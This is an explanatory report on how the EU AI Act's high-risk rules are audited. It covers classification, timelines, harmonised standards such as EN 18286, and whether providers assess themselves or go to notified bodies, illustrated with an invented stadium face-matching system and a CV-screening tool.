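# How audits of high-risk AI systems under the EU AI Act check procedures and results

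## What the AI Act requires of high-risk systems, and who checks it

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts AI systems by the risk they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act bans a few practices and imposes no duties on most systems. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* put the share of systems without duties at 85%, an estimate from the time of the proposal. The heaviest duties fall on systems the Act classes as high-risk. A company that develops such a system must show that the system conforms to the Act before selling it, and must keep showing this afterwards.

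An auditor who checks that claim looks at whether the company has written procedures and follows them, and whether the system itself performs as the Act requires. A company can do well on one and badly on the other, so it matters which a given audit covers.

The high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so evidence on how such audits work in practice comes mainly from medical devices, the certification of management systems, and other fields with a longer record of auditing.

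### Which systems are high-risk

An AI system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. The first, under Article 6(1), covers AI in products such as medical devices, lifts and toys, which the EU safety laws listed in Annex I already regulate. The AI system must be the product itself or a safety component of it, and the product must require assessment by an outside body. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery.

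*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), the amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed this route. A component that serves only convenience, efficiency or non-safety quality control no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The amendment also moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, alongside sectors such as civil aviation. For products in Section B, the sector's own law imposes the requirements on the manufacturer, and the AI Act's conformity assessment does not apply directly.

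Article 6(2) and Annex III classify systems as high-risk by what people use them for. Annex III lists uses in eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment, access to essential services, and law enforcement. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A provider that relies on this exemption must document its reasoning before sale and register the system, and a national authority can ask to see the reasoning. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people.

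Both routes depend on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider whose advertising promotes high-risk uses cannot avoid the classification by excluding those uses in its terms of service. Providers classify their own systems, and the authorities supervise the classification. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give a final interpretation.

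### Two invented examples

Two fictional products illustrate the rules. One is a face-matching system for stadiums. Cameras scan the stands during a game, and software compares each face with a database of people banned by the stadium. When the similarity score passes a threshold, a steward receives an alert and walks over to check. The software can wrongly flag an innocent visitor, whom the steward then confronts, or miss a banned person, who stays in the stadium.

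The invented system is high-risk because it scans the crowd. Annex III covers remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance. In draft examples from the European Commission, this includes stadium cameras in walls or ceilings that identify offenders after an incident. It does not include a camera at the entrance that looks for blacklisted visitors, because visitors actively step in front of it to get in. Annex III covers biometric systems only so far as the law permits their use, and the example assumes that national law permits this one. It also assumes that the stadium enforces its own bans and does not act for the police, since the Act separately prohibits most real-time identification for law enforcement in public spaces.

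The other product is a CV-screening tool sold to employers. It scores applications against the job description and ranks them. A recruiter may read only those at the top, so an applicant with a low score can be rejected without anyone reading their application. The Commission's overview lists CV-sorting software for recruitment among the high-risk uses. The tool evaluates individual applicants from their personal data, which is profiling, so its provider cannot use the exemption in Article 6(3).

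### Who the parties are

Article 3 defines the Act's terms. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's version of the full text, marks the latest changes. The provider is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. It carries most of the duties. The deployer is an organisation that uses the system under its own authority. In the examples, the software companies are the providers, and the stadium operators and employers are the deployers.

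These roles can change under Article 25. A recruitment agency that sells the CV tool under its own brand becomes a provider and takes on a provider's obligations. So does an employer that substantially modifies the tool, or a company that repurposes an ordinary text-ranking program for hiring.

A notified body is an independent organisation, often a commercial testing or certification company, that a member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments. Some high-risk systems cannot be sold without its certificate, but for many others the provider does the assessment itself. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems can currently involve a notified body, so the stadium system may need one but the CV tool will not.

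Each member state designates a market surveillance authority, a public body that checks systems already on the market. It can demand documents, investigate and ultimately have a system taken off the market. For some systems, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, does this instead of the national authorities. For example, if the company behind the CV tool had also developed the general-purpose language model the tool runs on, the AI Office would supervise that company. National authorities would still supervise employers that bought the tool.

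Job applicants and stadium visitors have no role in the assessment, though they are the people whom a bad system harms.

### From requirement to CE marking

The Act borrows its machinery from EU product-safety law. In that model, the legislature states what a product must achieve in general terms, and standards bodies work out the technical detail. The manufacturer then shows that its product conforms, marks it and sells it anywhere in the Union. Public authorities mostly check afterwards. Applied to a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III, the chain runs as follows:

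1. The provider builds the system to meet Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. This section covers risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, instructions for deployers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider also sets up a quality management system, the documented policies and procedures that Article 17 requires.
2. The provider or a notified body carries out the conformity assessment, the process of showing whether the system meets those requirements.
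3. The provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, a written statement by which it takes responsibility for the system's compliance.
4. The provider affixes the CE marking, the same two letters that appear on toys and electrical goods. Software can carry it in digital form.
5. The provider registers itself and the system in an EU database.
6. After the sale, the provider monitors how the system performs in use and reports serious incidents, and market surveillance authorities can examine the system at any time.

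The Act defines the CE marking as a marking by which the provider "indicates" that the system conforms. The marking is easy to mistake for official approval, but the CV tool can carry it without any public authority having examined the tool. Assurance that the tool conforms comes from the provider's own assessment and the prospect of a later inspection.

Harmonised standards are important in this process because the Act's requirements are general. Article 15, for example, requires an appropriate level of accuracy but gives no number. Once a harmonised standard's reference appears in the Official Journal of the EU, a provider that follows the standard benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means authorities initially assume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. Following a standard is voluntary, but a provider that does not follow one has to justify its own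 answers to questions such as how accurate the system needs to be.

### When the duties apply, and why the dates moved

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The 2026 amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028.

The amended Article 113 postpones only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the requirements for systems, and the obligations of providers and deployers. The general date of application is still 2 August 2026, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms. The articles on conformity assessment, CE marking and registration, in Section 5 of the same chapter, therefore already apply, as does Chapter IX, on post-market monitoring, incident reporting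 and market surveillance. Read alone, these provisions would suggest that the provider of the stadium system must already report serious incidents.

Obligations outside the three postponed sections may formally apply, but nobody is yet subject to them. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a December presentation to officials from the member states, explains that no AI system counts as high-risk while Article 6 does not apply. The presentation concerned the Commission's proposal, not the final law. Its reasoning still holds, since the adopted text postpones the same three sections and exempts only Article 6(5) from the delay, which tells the Commission to issue classification guidelines. Later official statements agree. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* limits the enforcement that began in August 2026 to general-purpose AI models,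 prohibited practices, transparency rules and AI literacy. Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, dates the duty to report serious incidents from December 2027 and August 2028.

A market surveillance authority could act against the stadium system's provider if the provider had built a face database by indiscriminately scraping the internet, which the Act has banned since February 2025. The authority could not yet act against the provider under the high-risk rules for poor risk management or a high rate of false matches. The monitoring and surveillance rules will take effect for Annex III systems on 2 December 2027 without further legislation.

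The delay was mainly due to late standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023. The bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and a second one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only the standard on quality management systems, which covers the provider's organisation and procedures. The rest, including those on accuracy and robustness, were still in development. According to the amendment's recitals, the delay was also due to member states being slow to set up their authorities and the framework for conformity assessment.

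The Commission wanted the duties to start once standards and other support were available, with the present dates as the latest possible start. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) recounts that Parliament and Council rejected this and chose fixed dates. The duties will therefore begin whether or not the standards are ready. The Commission responds that standards are voluntary and that its own guidelines can fill the gap. That keeps the law workable, but guidelines do not carry a presumption of conformity, so providers and auditors who rely on them will be less certain about what is enough.

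### Systems already on the market

Many high-risk systems will escape the new duties for years, because Article 111 protects those already on sale. The Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant start date only if its design changes significantly from that date on. (The Commission's answers to frequent questions still gave the old cut-off of August 2026 after the amendment had moved it.)

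The protection applies to a system's type and model, so it also covers copies sold later. If the provider of the CV tool lawfully sells it to one employer in the spring of 2027, it can keep selling the tool to new employers in 2028 and after without a conformity assessment, as long as the design stays the same. A competitor that launches a similar tool in January 2028 must comply in full. Providers therefore have a reason to launch before December 2027, and the first audits will mostly concern new or redesigned systems.

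How much protection this gives depends on what counts as a significant change. Recital 177 of the Act equates it in substance with a "substantial modification", which is a change that the initial conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. That test is hard to apply to older systems because they never had an initial conformity assessment. A provider that retrains its CV-screening tool on new applications every few months cannot easily tell from the text when it has lost the exemption.

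Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes. A CV tool made for government ministries would therefore need a conformity assessment by then, while an identical tool sold only to private employers might never need one. Components of the EU's large-scale IT systems listed in Annex X have until 31 December 2030 to comply, if they were on the market before 2 August 2027.

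## Which requirements are procedures and which are results

The provider of a high-risk AI system has different kinds of obligations, and an auditor needs different evidence for each. A procedural duty requires the provider to have a procedure and follow it. For example, the provider of the CV-screening tool must examine the tool's training data for bias. A system requirement is a property the AI system must have, such as an appropriate level of accuracy in scoring applications. An outcome is what happens to people when an employer uses the tool, such as a qualified applicant losing the chance of an interview.

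Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others. The provider may follow a well-written procedure for examining its data every month and still not notice that the tool marks down applicants who took a career break. Or the tool may score applications accurately, but a recruiter with 800 of them reads only the top ten, so a good applicant ranked eleventh gets no reply. Outcomes depend partly on the deployer, so a provider cannot fully demonstrate them before selling the tool.

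Auditors check procedures by reading documents and records and talking to staff. They check system requirements by testing the system themselves or examining the provider's test reports. Evidence on outcomes comes mostly from the system's use.

### The articles, sorted

Ten articles contain most of what an audit covers. The Act does not use the categories above, so how this table sorts the requirements is an interpretation. The table uses the amended text as Osborne Clarke reproduces it.

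| Article | Subject | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | Procedural duty and system requirement | The provider must keep identifying and reducing risks, and the risk that remains must be acceptable. |
| 10 | Data and data governance | Procedural duty and system requirement | The provider must follow data management practices, and the data sets must be relevant and sufficiently representative. |
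| 11 | Technical documentation | Procedural duty | The provider must write a file on the system and keep it up to date. |
| 12 | Record-keeping | System requirement | The system must be able to log events automatically. |
| 13 | Transparency | Procedural duty and system requirement | Deployers must be able to interpret the output, and the provider must supply instructions for use. |
| 14 | Human oversight | System requirement | The design must let people monitor the system, override it and stop it. |
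| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | System requirement | The system must perform at an appropriate level throughout its life. |
| 17 | Quality management system | Procedural duty | The provider must have written policies, procedures and instructions. |
| 72 | Post-market monitoring | Procedural duty | The provider must collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use. |
| 73 | Serious incidents | Procedural duty | The provider must report certain outcomes, such as a death, to the authorities. |

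Articles 9 to 15 make up most of Chapter III, Section 2, "Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems". The title is slightly misleading because Article 11 and most of Article 9 set requirements for what the provider does rather than for the system.

None of the ten articles sets an outcome that a provider must achieve, such as a maximum number of wrongful rejections. The provider has to predict harmful outcomes under Article 9, watch for them under Article 72 and report the serious ones under Article 73. (Article 82 separately allows an authority to act against a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk.)

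A provider can meet one half of a mixed article and fail the other. Article 10 requires the provider of the CV tool to examine its data sets for possible biases and to look for gaps. It also requires the data to be sufficiently representative of the people on whom employers will use the tool. Minutes of a bias review are evidence that the provider examined the data for biases, but they are little evidence that the data are representative. An auditor can check that only by comparing the data with the population of applicants. Data quality belongs with the system requirements because an auditor can measure it, although strictly speaking it is a property of the material that went into the system.

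Article 14 also affects the deployer's conduct. For remote biometric identification, such as the stadium system, the oversight measures must ensure that the deployer takes no action on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The Act makes an exception for some uses by police and border authorities. The provider can build a screen that requires two confirmations, but it cannot ensure that the second steward looks carefully.

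### Why there is no pass mark

The Act sets no numerical minimum for a system's performance. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and Article 9 requires the residual risk to be "acceptable". Data must be "sufficiently" representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors. Article 8 requires the provider to meet these requirements in light of the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. An error rate that is adequate for one product may therefore be too high for another, or for the same product some years later.

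A single figure would be hard to set. Suppose the face-matching software wrongly flags one innocent visitor in a thousand. In a stadium with 40,000 visitors, stewards would confront about 40 innocent people at every game. In a hall with 500 seats, the same software would produce about one false alarm every two events. The legislature would have had to set a number for each use and setting, and revise those numbers as the technology improved.

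Most of the numerical requirements in the Act govern what people do. A provider must normally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, and two people must confirm a match made by a remote biometric identification system. An auditor can check such rules from dates and records, without judging what is appropriate. Some requirements for the system itself are equally exact. The logs of a remote biometric identification system must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which images produced a match, and who verified the result. But for accuracy and robustness, where the system's errors matter most, the auditor has to judge what is appropriate.

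Article 9 makes that judgement somewhat easier, because the provider must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it defined beforehand. The provider sets the pass mark, since the Act does not fix one. Choosing the threshold after seeing the results is a clear breach, but it is much harder for an auditor to show that a threshold set beforehand was too lenient.

### An attempt to turn the Act into checks

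In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) tried to turn this general wording into a list of things an assessor can verify. They first grouped the Act's obligations under eleven headings. Seven, including human oversight, transparency and fairness, come from the ethics guidelines of an expert group that advised the European Commission. The other four are quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping.

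They then split each heading into smaller requirements and looked for an established way to check each one. They drew on the EU's data protection law, international standards and an auditors' manual, and turned to the scientific literature where those sources did not specify technical checks.

Each check received two labels, a type and a target. The type is either control or test. A control is a process-based safeguard, such as a governance structure or a documentation practice, and a test is an empirical evaluation of how a system behaves. The target is the data, the model, the provider's processes or the final product, and a check can have more than one.

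The paper's tables list 66 checks, made up of 53 controls and 13 tests. Some checks have more than one target, so the counts overlap. Processes are covered by 45 checks, the final product by 25, data by 17 and the model by 9. Twenty-four checks cover only processes, and just one covers only the model. Five of the 13 tests come under technical robustness and safety, and none come under human oversight, accountability, quality management or record-keeping.

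The four-fifths figure applies to the checks the researchers chose, not to the Act as a whole. They do not present the list as exhaustive, and dividing the requirements differently would change the count. Some checks also go beyond the ten articles above, such as verifying that the provider has appointed an independent ethics committee or officer.

The division between controls and tests also differs from the division between procedural duties and system requirements. One control is to confirm that a human operator can take over from the system at any time, which is a property of the system. Some of the tests, however, only involve checking that the provider has done some testing. For red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, the assessor checks whether the provider carries out such attacks, and could do this from the provider's records without examining the system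 itself.

The list covers accuracy least thoroughly. The only check under "Accuracy & Uncertainty" is calibration, or whether the model's confidence scores match how often it is right. A face-matching system that is right 60% of the time, and reports 60% confidence, is perfectly calibrated but of little use in a stadium. Another check, under technical documentation, is whether the provider has compiled evidence of performance and linked it to the system's requirements and risks, but the assessor still has to decide whether the performance is good enough.

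Buscemi and colleagues applied their list to software that detects cyberattacks on vehicles' internal networks, in a project with the Swedish manufacturer Scania that was still under way when they wrote. The project illustrates how the list can organise an assessment, but it cannot show whether systems that pass the checks work better than those that fail.

### What the quality management standard requires

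Harmonised standards are meant to supply much of the detail the Act leaves out. The first to be ready, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management systems and mainly supports Article 17.

The current text of *Article 17*, on the AI Act Service Desk, lists 13 aspects that a quality management system must cover. They include a strategy for complying with the Act, procedures for design and testing, data management, the risk management system, record-keeping, and a framework that assigns responsibility to managers and staff. One aspect concerns which tests the provider carries out and how often. None is a test result, although the quality management system as a whole must ensure compliance with the Act.

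A small provider may implement all this more simply, and the 2026 amendment extended that allowance to small mid-cap companies, which are somewhat larger. The provider must still be rigorous enough for its AI systems to comply.

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286*, the October 2025 draft of the standard, turns Article 17 into instructions, though the final text differs in places. The draft defines quality as a set of characteristics that fulfils regulatory requirements. This is narrower than the definition in ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, which includes customers' expectations. A CV tool may please employers by saving them time, but that does not count as quality under the draft.

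Much of the draft describes a chain from the law to the finished system. In outline, the provider must:

1. identify the legal requirements that apply to its AI systems;
2. choose how to meet them, using harmonised standards, other standards or its own technical solutions;
3. translate them into requirements for each system that are complete, unambiguous and possible to verify;
4. write test plans with methods and "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results;
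5. carry out the tests, complete validation before the system goes on the market, and keep written evidence.

A provider that uses its own solution in step 2 must justify it in the technical documentation and give objective evidence that the solution meets the Act's requirements. Step 4 resembles Article 9's rule on thresholds. The draft contains no limit, but the provider of the stadium system has to state one for false matches. An auditor can check that this limit exists and that the system stayed within it.

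The draft does address several ways in which written procedures can lose touch with the product. If the provider buys training data or a model, it must show that these remain under the control of its quality management system. When it finds a non-conformity in one AI system, it has to determine whether its other systems have the same fault. If it retrains a tool regularly, it can describe the planned changes in advance, with test methods and limits for accepting each new version. The draft also counts a quality management system as effective only if the AI systems it covers meet the applicable requirements too, so an auditor who applied that clause strictly would have to check the systems as well as the paperwork.

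Other parts of the draft are weaker. The draft gives recruitment software as an example of where consulting workers and their representatives is "essential", but the clause it illustrates only recommends that providers consider consultation. A provider of recruitment software could therefore skip consultation and still conform to that clause.

### How it differs from ISO/IEC 42001

Organisations that develop or use AI can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001:2023, the international standard for AI management systems, and many companies will ask whether an existing certificate is enough for the AI Act. The standard's requirements concern processes, and Buscemi and colleagues note that it does not specify verification procedures for the Act.

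The two standards share much of their structure, and the draft of EN 18286 adapts several passages from ISO/IEC 42001. A clause-by-clause comparison in an annex to the draft lists no counterpart in ISO/IEC 42001 for the strategy for regulatory compliance, or for the chapter on operation and control, which covers suppliers, changes to AI systems, post-market monitoring and serious incidents. Even where the wording is similar, the purpose can differ. An organisation certified under ISO/IEC 42001 pursues the objectives it has set for its own management of AI, while objectives under EN 18286 must serve compliance with the Act.

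A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has therefore already done part of the work on roles, training, document control and internal reviews. But the certificate gives it no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, and the company would still have to add whatever the Act requires that the standard doesn't cover. Under Article 17, providers in regulated sectors can also build on a system they already have. For example, a medical device manufacturer can include the Act's 13 aspects in the quality management system it runs under medical device law.

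### The standards that are still missing

EN 18286 sends providers to other standards for the properties of the system itself. The draft names those below. It classes the one on bias as a supporting standard and the rest as primary ones, and the prefix "prEN" marks each as unfinished:

| Subject | Draft standard | Article it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | 9 |
| Quality and governance of data sets | prEN 18284 | 10 |
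| Bias in data sets and AI systems | prEN 18283 | 10 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | 12 |
| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | 15 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | 15 |

Two further drafts describe how to evaluate particular technologies. The one on computer vision would help evaluate the stadium system, and the one on language processing would help evaluate the CV tool.

These standards were all still in development in October 2026, but some had public drafts. iTeh Standards' catalogue lists Slovenian editions, dated July 2026, of the draft standards for cybersecurity (*prEN 18282*, 2026) and logging (*prEN 18229-1*, 2026). The logging draft seems to have become narrower. Its working title in October 2025 also included transparency and human oversight, but the July 2026 title mentions only logging. CEN and CENELEC are also preparing an overview of how the standards fit together, but according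 to StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, it will contain no requirements and give no presumption of conformity.

If the missing standards are not ready by December 2027, an auditor will have an agreed European text for judging whether the stadium system's provider runs its tests properly, but not for judging whether the system's false match rate is low enough.

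### Does EN 18286 give a presumption of conformity?

A standard published by CEN and CENELEC provides the presumption of conformity only once its reference is cited in the Official Journal. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission first reviews the published standard against the Act, and submits its reference only if the standard reflects the law accurately. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), a July press release from the British standards body, already described EN 18286 as providing a presumption, although CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) had said the citation was expected later in the year.

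Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) records that the harmonised standard became applicable on 14 October 2026, after its citation that month in the Official Journal through Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es.

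It is still legally unclear whether the presumption covers quality management systems. Under Article 40(1), a high-risk AI system that conforms to a cited standard is presumed to conform to the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III, so far as the standard covers them. Section 2 contains Articles 8 to 15, but the duty to have a quality management system comes from Article 17, which is in Section 3. Article 40(1) also refers to AI systems that conform to a standard, whereas a quality management system belongs to an organisation.

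Read literally, Article 40(1) gives EN 18286 very little effect. An annex to the standard's October 2025 draft lists the provisions that its clauses support. Almost all are in Article 17, and one is Article 72. The only one from Section 2 is the first sentence of Article 11(1), on drawing up technical documentation. The annex labels all of these provisions "essential requirements", although the draft's own definition places the essential requirements in Section 2.

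A recital in the European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* supports the literal reading by describing the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15. A comparison with the EU's Medical Device Regulation also supports it. Article 8 of that regulation expressly extends the presumption to process requirements on manufacturers, including those for quality management. The AI Act has no such rule, although the legislature evidently knew how to write one.

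On the other side, Article 17(4) requires banks and other financial institutions to take account of the harmonised standards "referred to in Article 40" when they fulfil their quality management duty through financial services law. This requirement would be odd if Article 40 had nothing to do with quality management. The Commission also cited EN 18286 under the Act, which would have had little point if the citation had almost no effect. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* presents the standard as a clearer way to show conformity with Article 17 in particular.

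The literal reading fits the wording of Article 40(1) better, but authorities and notified bodies will probably accept the standard as a way to meet Article 17, because the Commission has endorsed it. In a dispute, a presumption would mean that an authority that doubts the provider's quality management system has to show what is wrong with it. Without a presumption, conformity to EN 18286 is good evidence, but the provider still has to show that it meets Article 17. A cautious provider would therefore keep evidence for each of the 13 aspects and not rely on the standard alone. A smaller company that simplifies its procedures under Article 17(2) will need some of that evidence in any case, because the draft's annex excludes that rule and the company cannot use the standard to prove that it has kept enough of them.

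## Who carries out the assessment: the provider or a notified body

Under Article 43 of the Act, whether a provider assesses its own system or needs an outside body depends on the system's use and on whether the provider has applied harmonised standards, not on how many people the system affects.

### How the Act assigns a route

The sequence below combines the text in the European Commission's *Article 43* with the changes that the European Parliament and Council made to it in 2026:

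1. Is the system high-risk because of a product law in Annex I? If that law is in Section A, as the laws on lifts and medical devices are, the provider follows the assessment procedure in that law, with additions from the AI Act. This holds even if the system also falls under Annex III. If the law is in Section B, only the sector's own procedure applies.
2. Does the use fall under points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which run from critical infrastructure to the administration of justice? If so, the provider uses internal control, the procedure in Annex VI.
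3. The remaining systems are biometric. Has the provider fully applied harmonised standards, or common specifications, for the requirements in Section 2? If so, it can choose between internal control and a notified body. If not, it must follow Annex VII, which involves a notified body.
4. Who carries out an Annex VII assessment? Normally it is a notified body of the provider's choice. A market surveillance authority takes its place if the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for an EU institution. If the AI Office supervises the system, the Commission is responsible and delegates the work to a notified body.

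Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can adopt when suitable standards are missing. If the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, the provider needs a notified body only for the restricted part.

For the CV tool, the sequence ends at step 2 because employment is point 4 of Annex III, so its provider uses internal control. The provider could also pay for a voluntary audit, but that would not replace internal control.

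The stadium system reaches step 3. Its provider cannot yet choose internal control, because EN 18286, the only standard cited so far, barely covers the requirements in Section 2. Unless the missing standards or common specifications are available in time, the provider will need a notified body.

A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, even if the system stays with the same deployer. For systems that continue to learn after sale, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation at the initial assessment. If the CV tool keeps learning from new applications, the exemption covers the changes its provider planned and documented in this way. Replacing the underlying language model would probably require a new assessment.

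### Internal control

*Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* requires three checks. The provider:

1. verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17;
2. examines the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements in Section 2;
3. verifies that the design and development process, and the post-market monitoring, are consistent with the technical documentation.

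Suppose the provider's documentation records that developers tested every version of the CV tool on applicants with career breaks. Under the last check, the provider must confirm that they did. Annex VI does not require new tests of the system, or require the person doing the checks to be independent of the development team.

The provider knows its system better than anyone else and has full access to the data, the code and the developers. It also doesn't have to wait for an outside body. Recital 125 of the Act adds that professional certifiers are experienced in product safety, while systems like the CV tool carry different risks. A company that has spent decades testing lifts has no obvious advantage in judging whether a hiring tool treats applicants fairly. The recital describes limiting outside assessment as suitable "at least in an initial phase".

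The weakness of self-assessment is that the provider earns money only if the system passes. The provider sets the thresholds, runs the tests and judges the results, and no outsider has to see the technical documentation before the system is sold. Even an honest provider can miss a problem that none of its staff has thought of.

Internal control also has no schedule of repeat audits. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that Annex VI has no counterpart to the surveillance of the quality management system under Annex VII. The provider of the CV tool must keep its procedures running and monitor the tool after sale, but no notified body checks that it does. If the provider neglects these duties, a market surveillance authority may find out only after a complaint or an incident.

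The Commission can extend the Annex VII procedure, or parts of it, to the other uses in Annex III without a new law from Parliament and the Council. Before doing so, it must consider how effective internal control has been and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. A shortage of notified bodies is therefore a legal reason to keep internal control, even where it works badly.

### Assessment by a notified body

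Under the procedure in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines the provider's quality management system and the AI system's technical documentation. It then continues to monitor the quality management system.

An outside body can refuse approval and has no stake in the product's sales. Jacobs and colleagues also see an advantage in combining checks. They consider a single inspection inconclusive if a system keeps learning or its workings are opaque, because its behaviour may change or be hard to predict. An assessor therefore also needs to know how the organisation handles such changes, and can learn only over time whether it follows its own procedures. Annex VII largely provides for both a review of these procedures and continued checks that they are followed.

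The provider chooses and pays the notified body, which gives the body a commercial reason to keep the provider satisfied. Annex VII requires the provider to declare that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body. This prevents parallel applications, but a provider can still apply first to the body it expects to be most lenient.

When standards are missing, Annex VII is compulsory for biometric systems, so a notified body must assess them when it has the least guidance. Two competent bodies could examine the stadium system and disagree about whether its rate of false matches is acceptable. Once the standards exist, the provider can apply them in full and do without a notified body. If it does, nobody outside the company will check before the sale whether it applied them correctly.

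### When a public authority is responsible

The provider of the stadium system might also sell a version to the police, who use it to search recorded footage for suspects. If that version needs an Annex VII assessment, the market surveillance authority carries it out. Under Article 74(8), this is a data protection authority or another authority that meets the same conditions of independence. For EU institutions, it is the European Data Protection Supervisor.

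Such an authority doesn't depend on the provider for business, and sensitive details of police work stay within the public sector. But it later supervises a system it approved itself, so finding a fault may mean admitting its own mistake. It also needs staff who can evaluate face recognition. The rule applies only to assessments under Annex VII. A police supplier that has fully applied the standards can choose internal control instead, and then no authority has to assess the system before the police use it.

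The 2026 amendment gave the AI Office a similar role through Article 75(1e). The AI Office supervises most AI systems built on a provider's own general-purpose model. It also supervises AI systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. If any of these systems is high-risk and requires third-party assessment, the AI Office is responsible for that assessment.

This will mainly affect biometric systems, because the other uses in Annex III go through internal control and the rule on general-purpose models excludes AI in regulated products. For example, it would cover the stadium system if the provider had built the software on its own general-purpose model, but it would not change the route for a CV tool built the same way.

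The amendment requires the Commission to entrust this work to a notified body acting on its behalf, so the AI Office will not normally do the testing itself. The Commission can withdraw the task immediately if the body performs it inadequately. The provider applies to the Commission, so the Commission, rather than the provider, appears to choose the auditor. That would remove one incentive for the auditor to be lenient, but the provider still pays the auditor directly.

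### AI in regulated products

For products in Section A of Annex I, the AI Act uses the assessment procedures that already exist in each sector. A single assessment covers both a surgical robot and the AI that controls it, which saves work and lets the assessor judge the AI as part of the product.

Most of these procedures, however, were not designed for AI. Each sector's law selects from a set of standard EU procedures called modules. Jacobs and colleagues matched the modules to the products in Annex I and found that many differ fundamentally from the procedure in Annex VII. Under some combinations of modules, a notified body examines the product's design but never audits the manufacturer's quality management system. This may suit a product that stays the same after it leaves the factory, but it can fail to detect that an AI system has become less accurate or more biased in use.

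The amended Article 43(3) closes most of this gap. An assessment under a sector's law must now also cover the quality management system required by Article 17. Points 3 and 5 of Annex VII, on examining that system and keeping it under surveillance, now apply as well.

The Commission's original proposal added the quality management system to the assessment but deleted the reference to the points in Annex VII on examining the technical documentation and testing the AI system. Jacobs and colleagues warned that, in sectors whose procedure relies only on quality assurance, a notified body could then have approved the organisation without assessing its AI. The final text kept those points, so the assessment has to cover both the quality management system and the AI system.

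Some sectoral laws let manufacturers avoid a third-party assessment if they apply harmonised standards for the product. The AI Act still allows this, but only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the requirements in Section 2. Nobody can meet this condition while those standards are missing. The amendment also leaves unclear who examines the quality management system under this option. Points 3 and 5 of Annex VII assume a notified body, but requiring one would defeat the option's purpose, so the manufacturer presumably examines the system alone.

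The option had also raised doubts about which products are high-risk. Under Article 6(1), AI in a product is high-risk only if the product must undergo third-party assessment. A strict reading would exclude toys and boats whose manufacturers can avoid a third party by following standards. Jacobs and colleagues argued that these products should still count as high-risk, because the condition in Article 43(3) would otherwise have no purpose. The amendment supports their reading, since under it a product can be high-risk and still be assessed without a third party.

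Another gap arises because the Medical Device Regulation exempts most custom-made devices from third-party assessment, including some in its highest risk class. AI in such a device is therefore not high-risk under Article 6(1), even if a doctor relies on it for a decision that could lead to a patient's death. Jacobs and colleagues call for this failure to be corrected urgently.

In September 2026, the TÜV-Verband warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that the pending reform of medical device law could remove the whole medical device sector from the AI Act. The association represents German testing companies, which would lose business if fewer products needed independent assessment.

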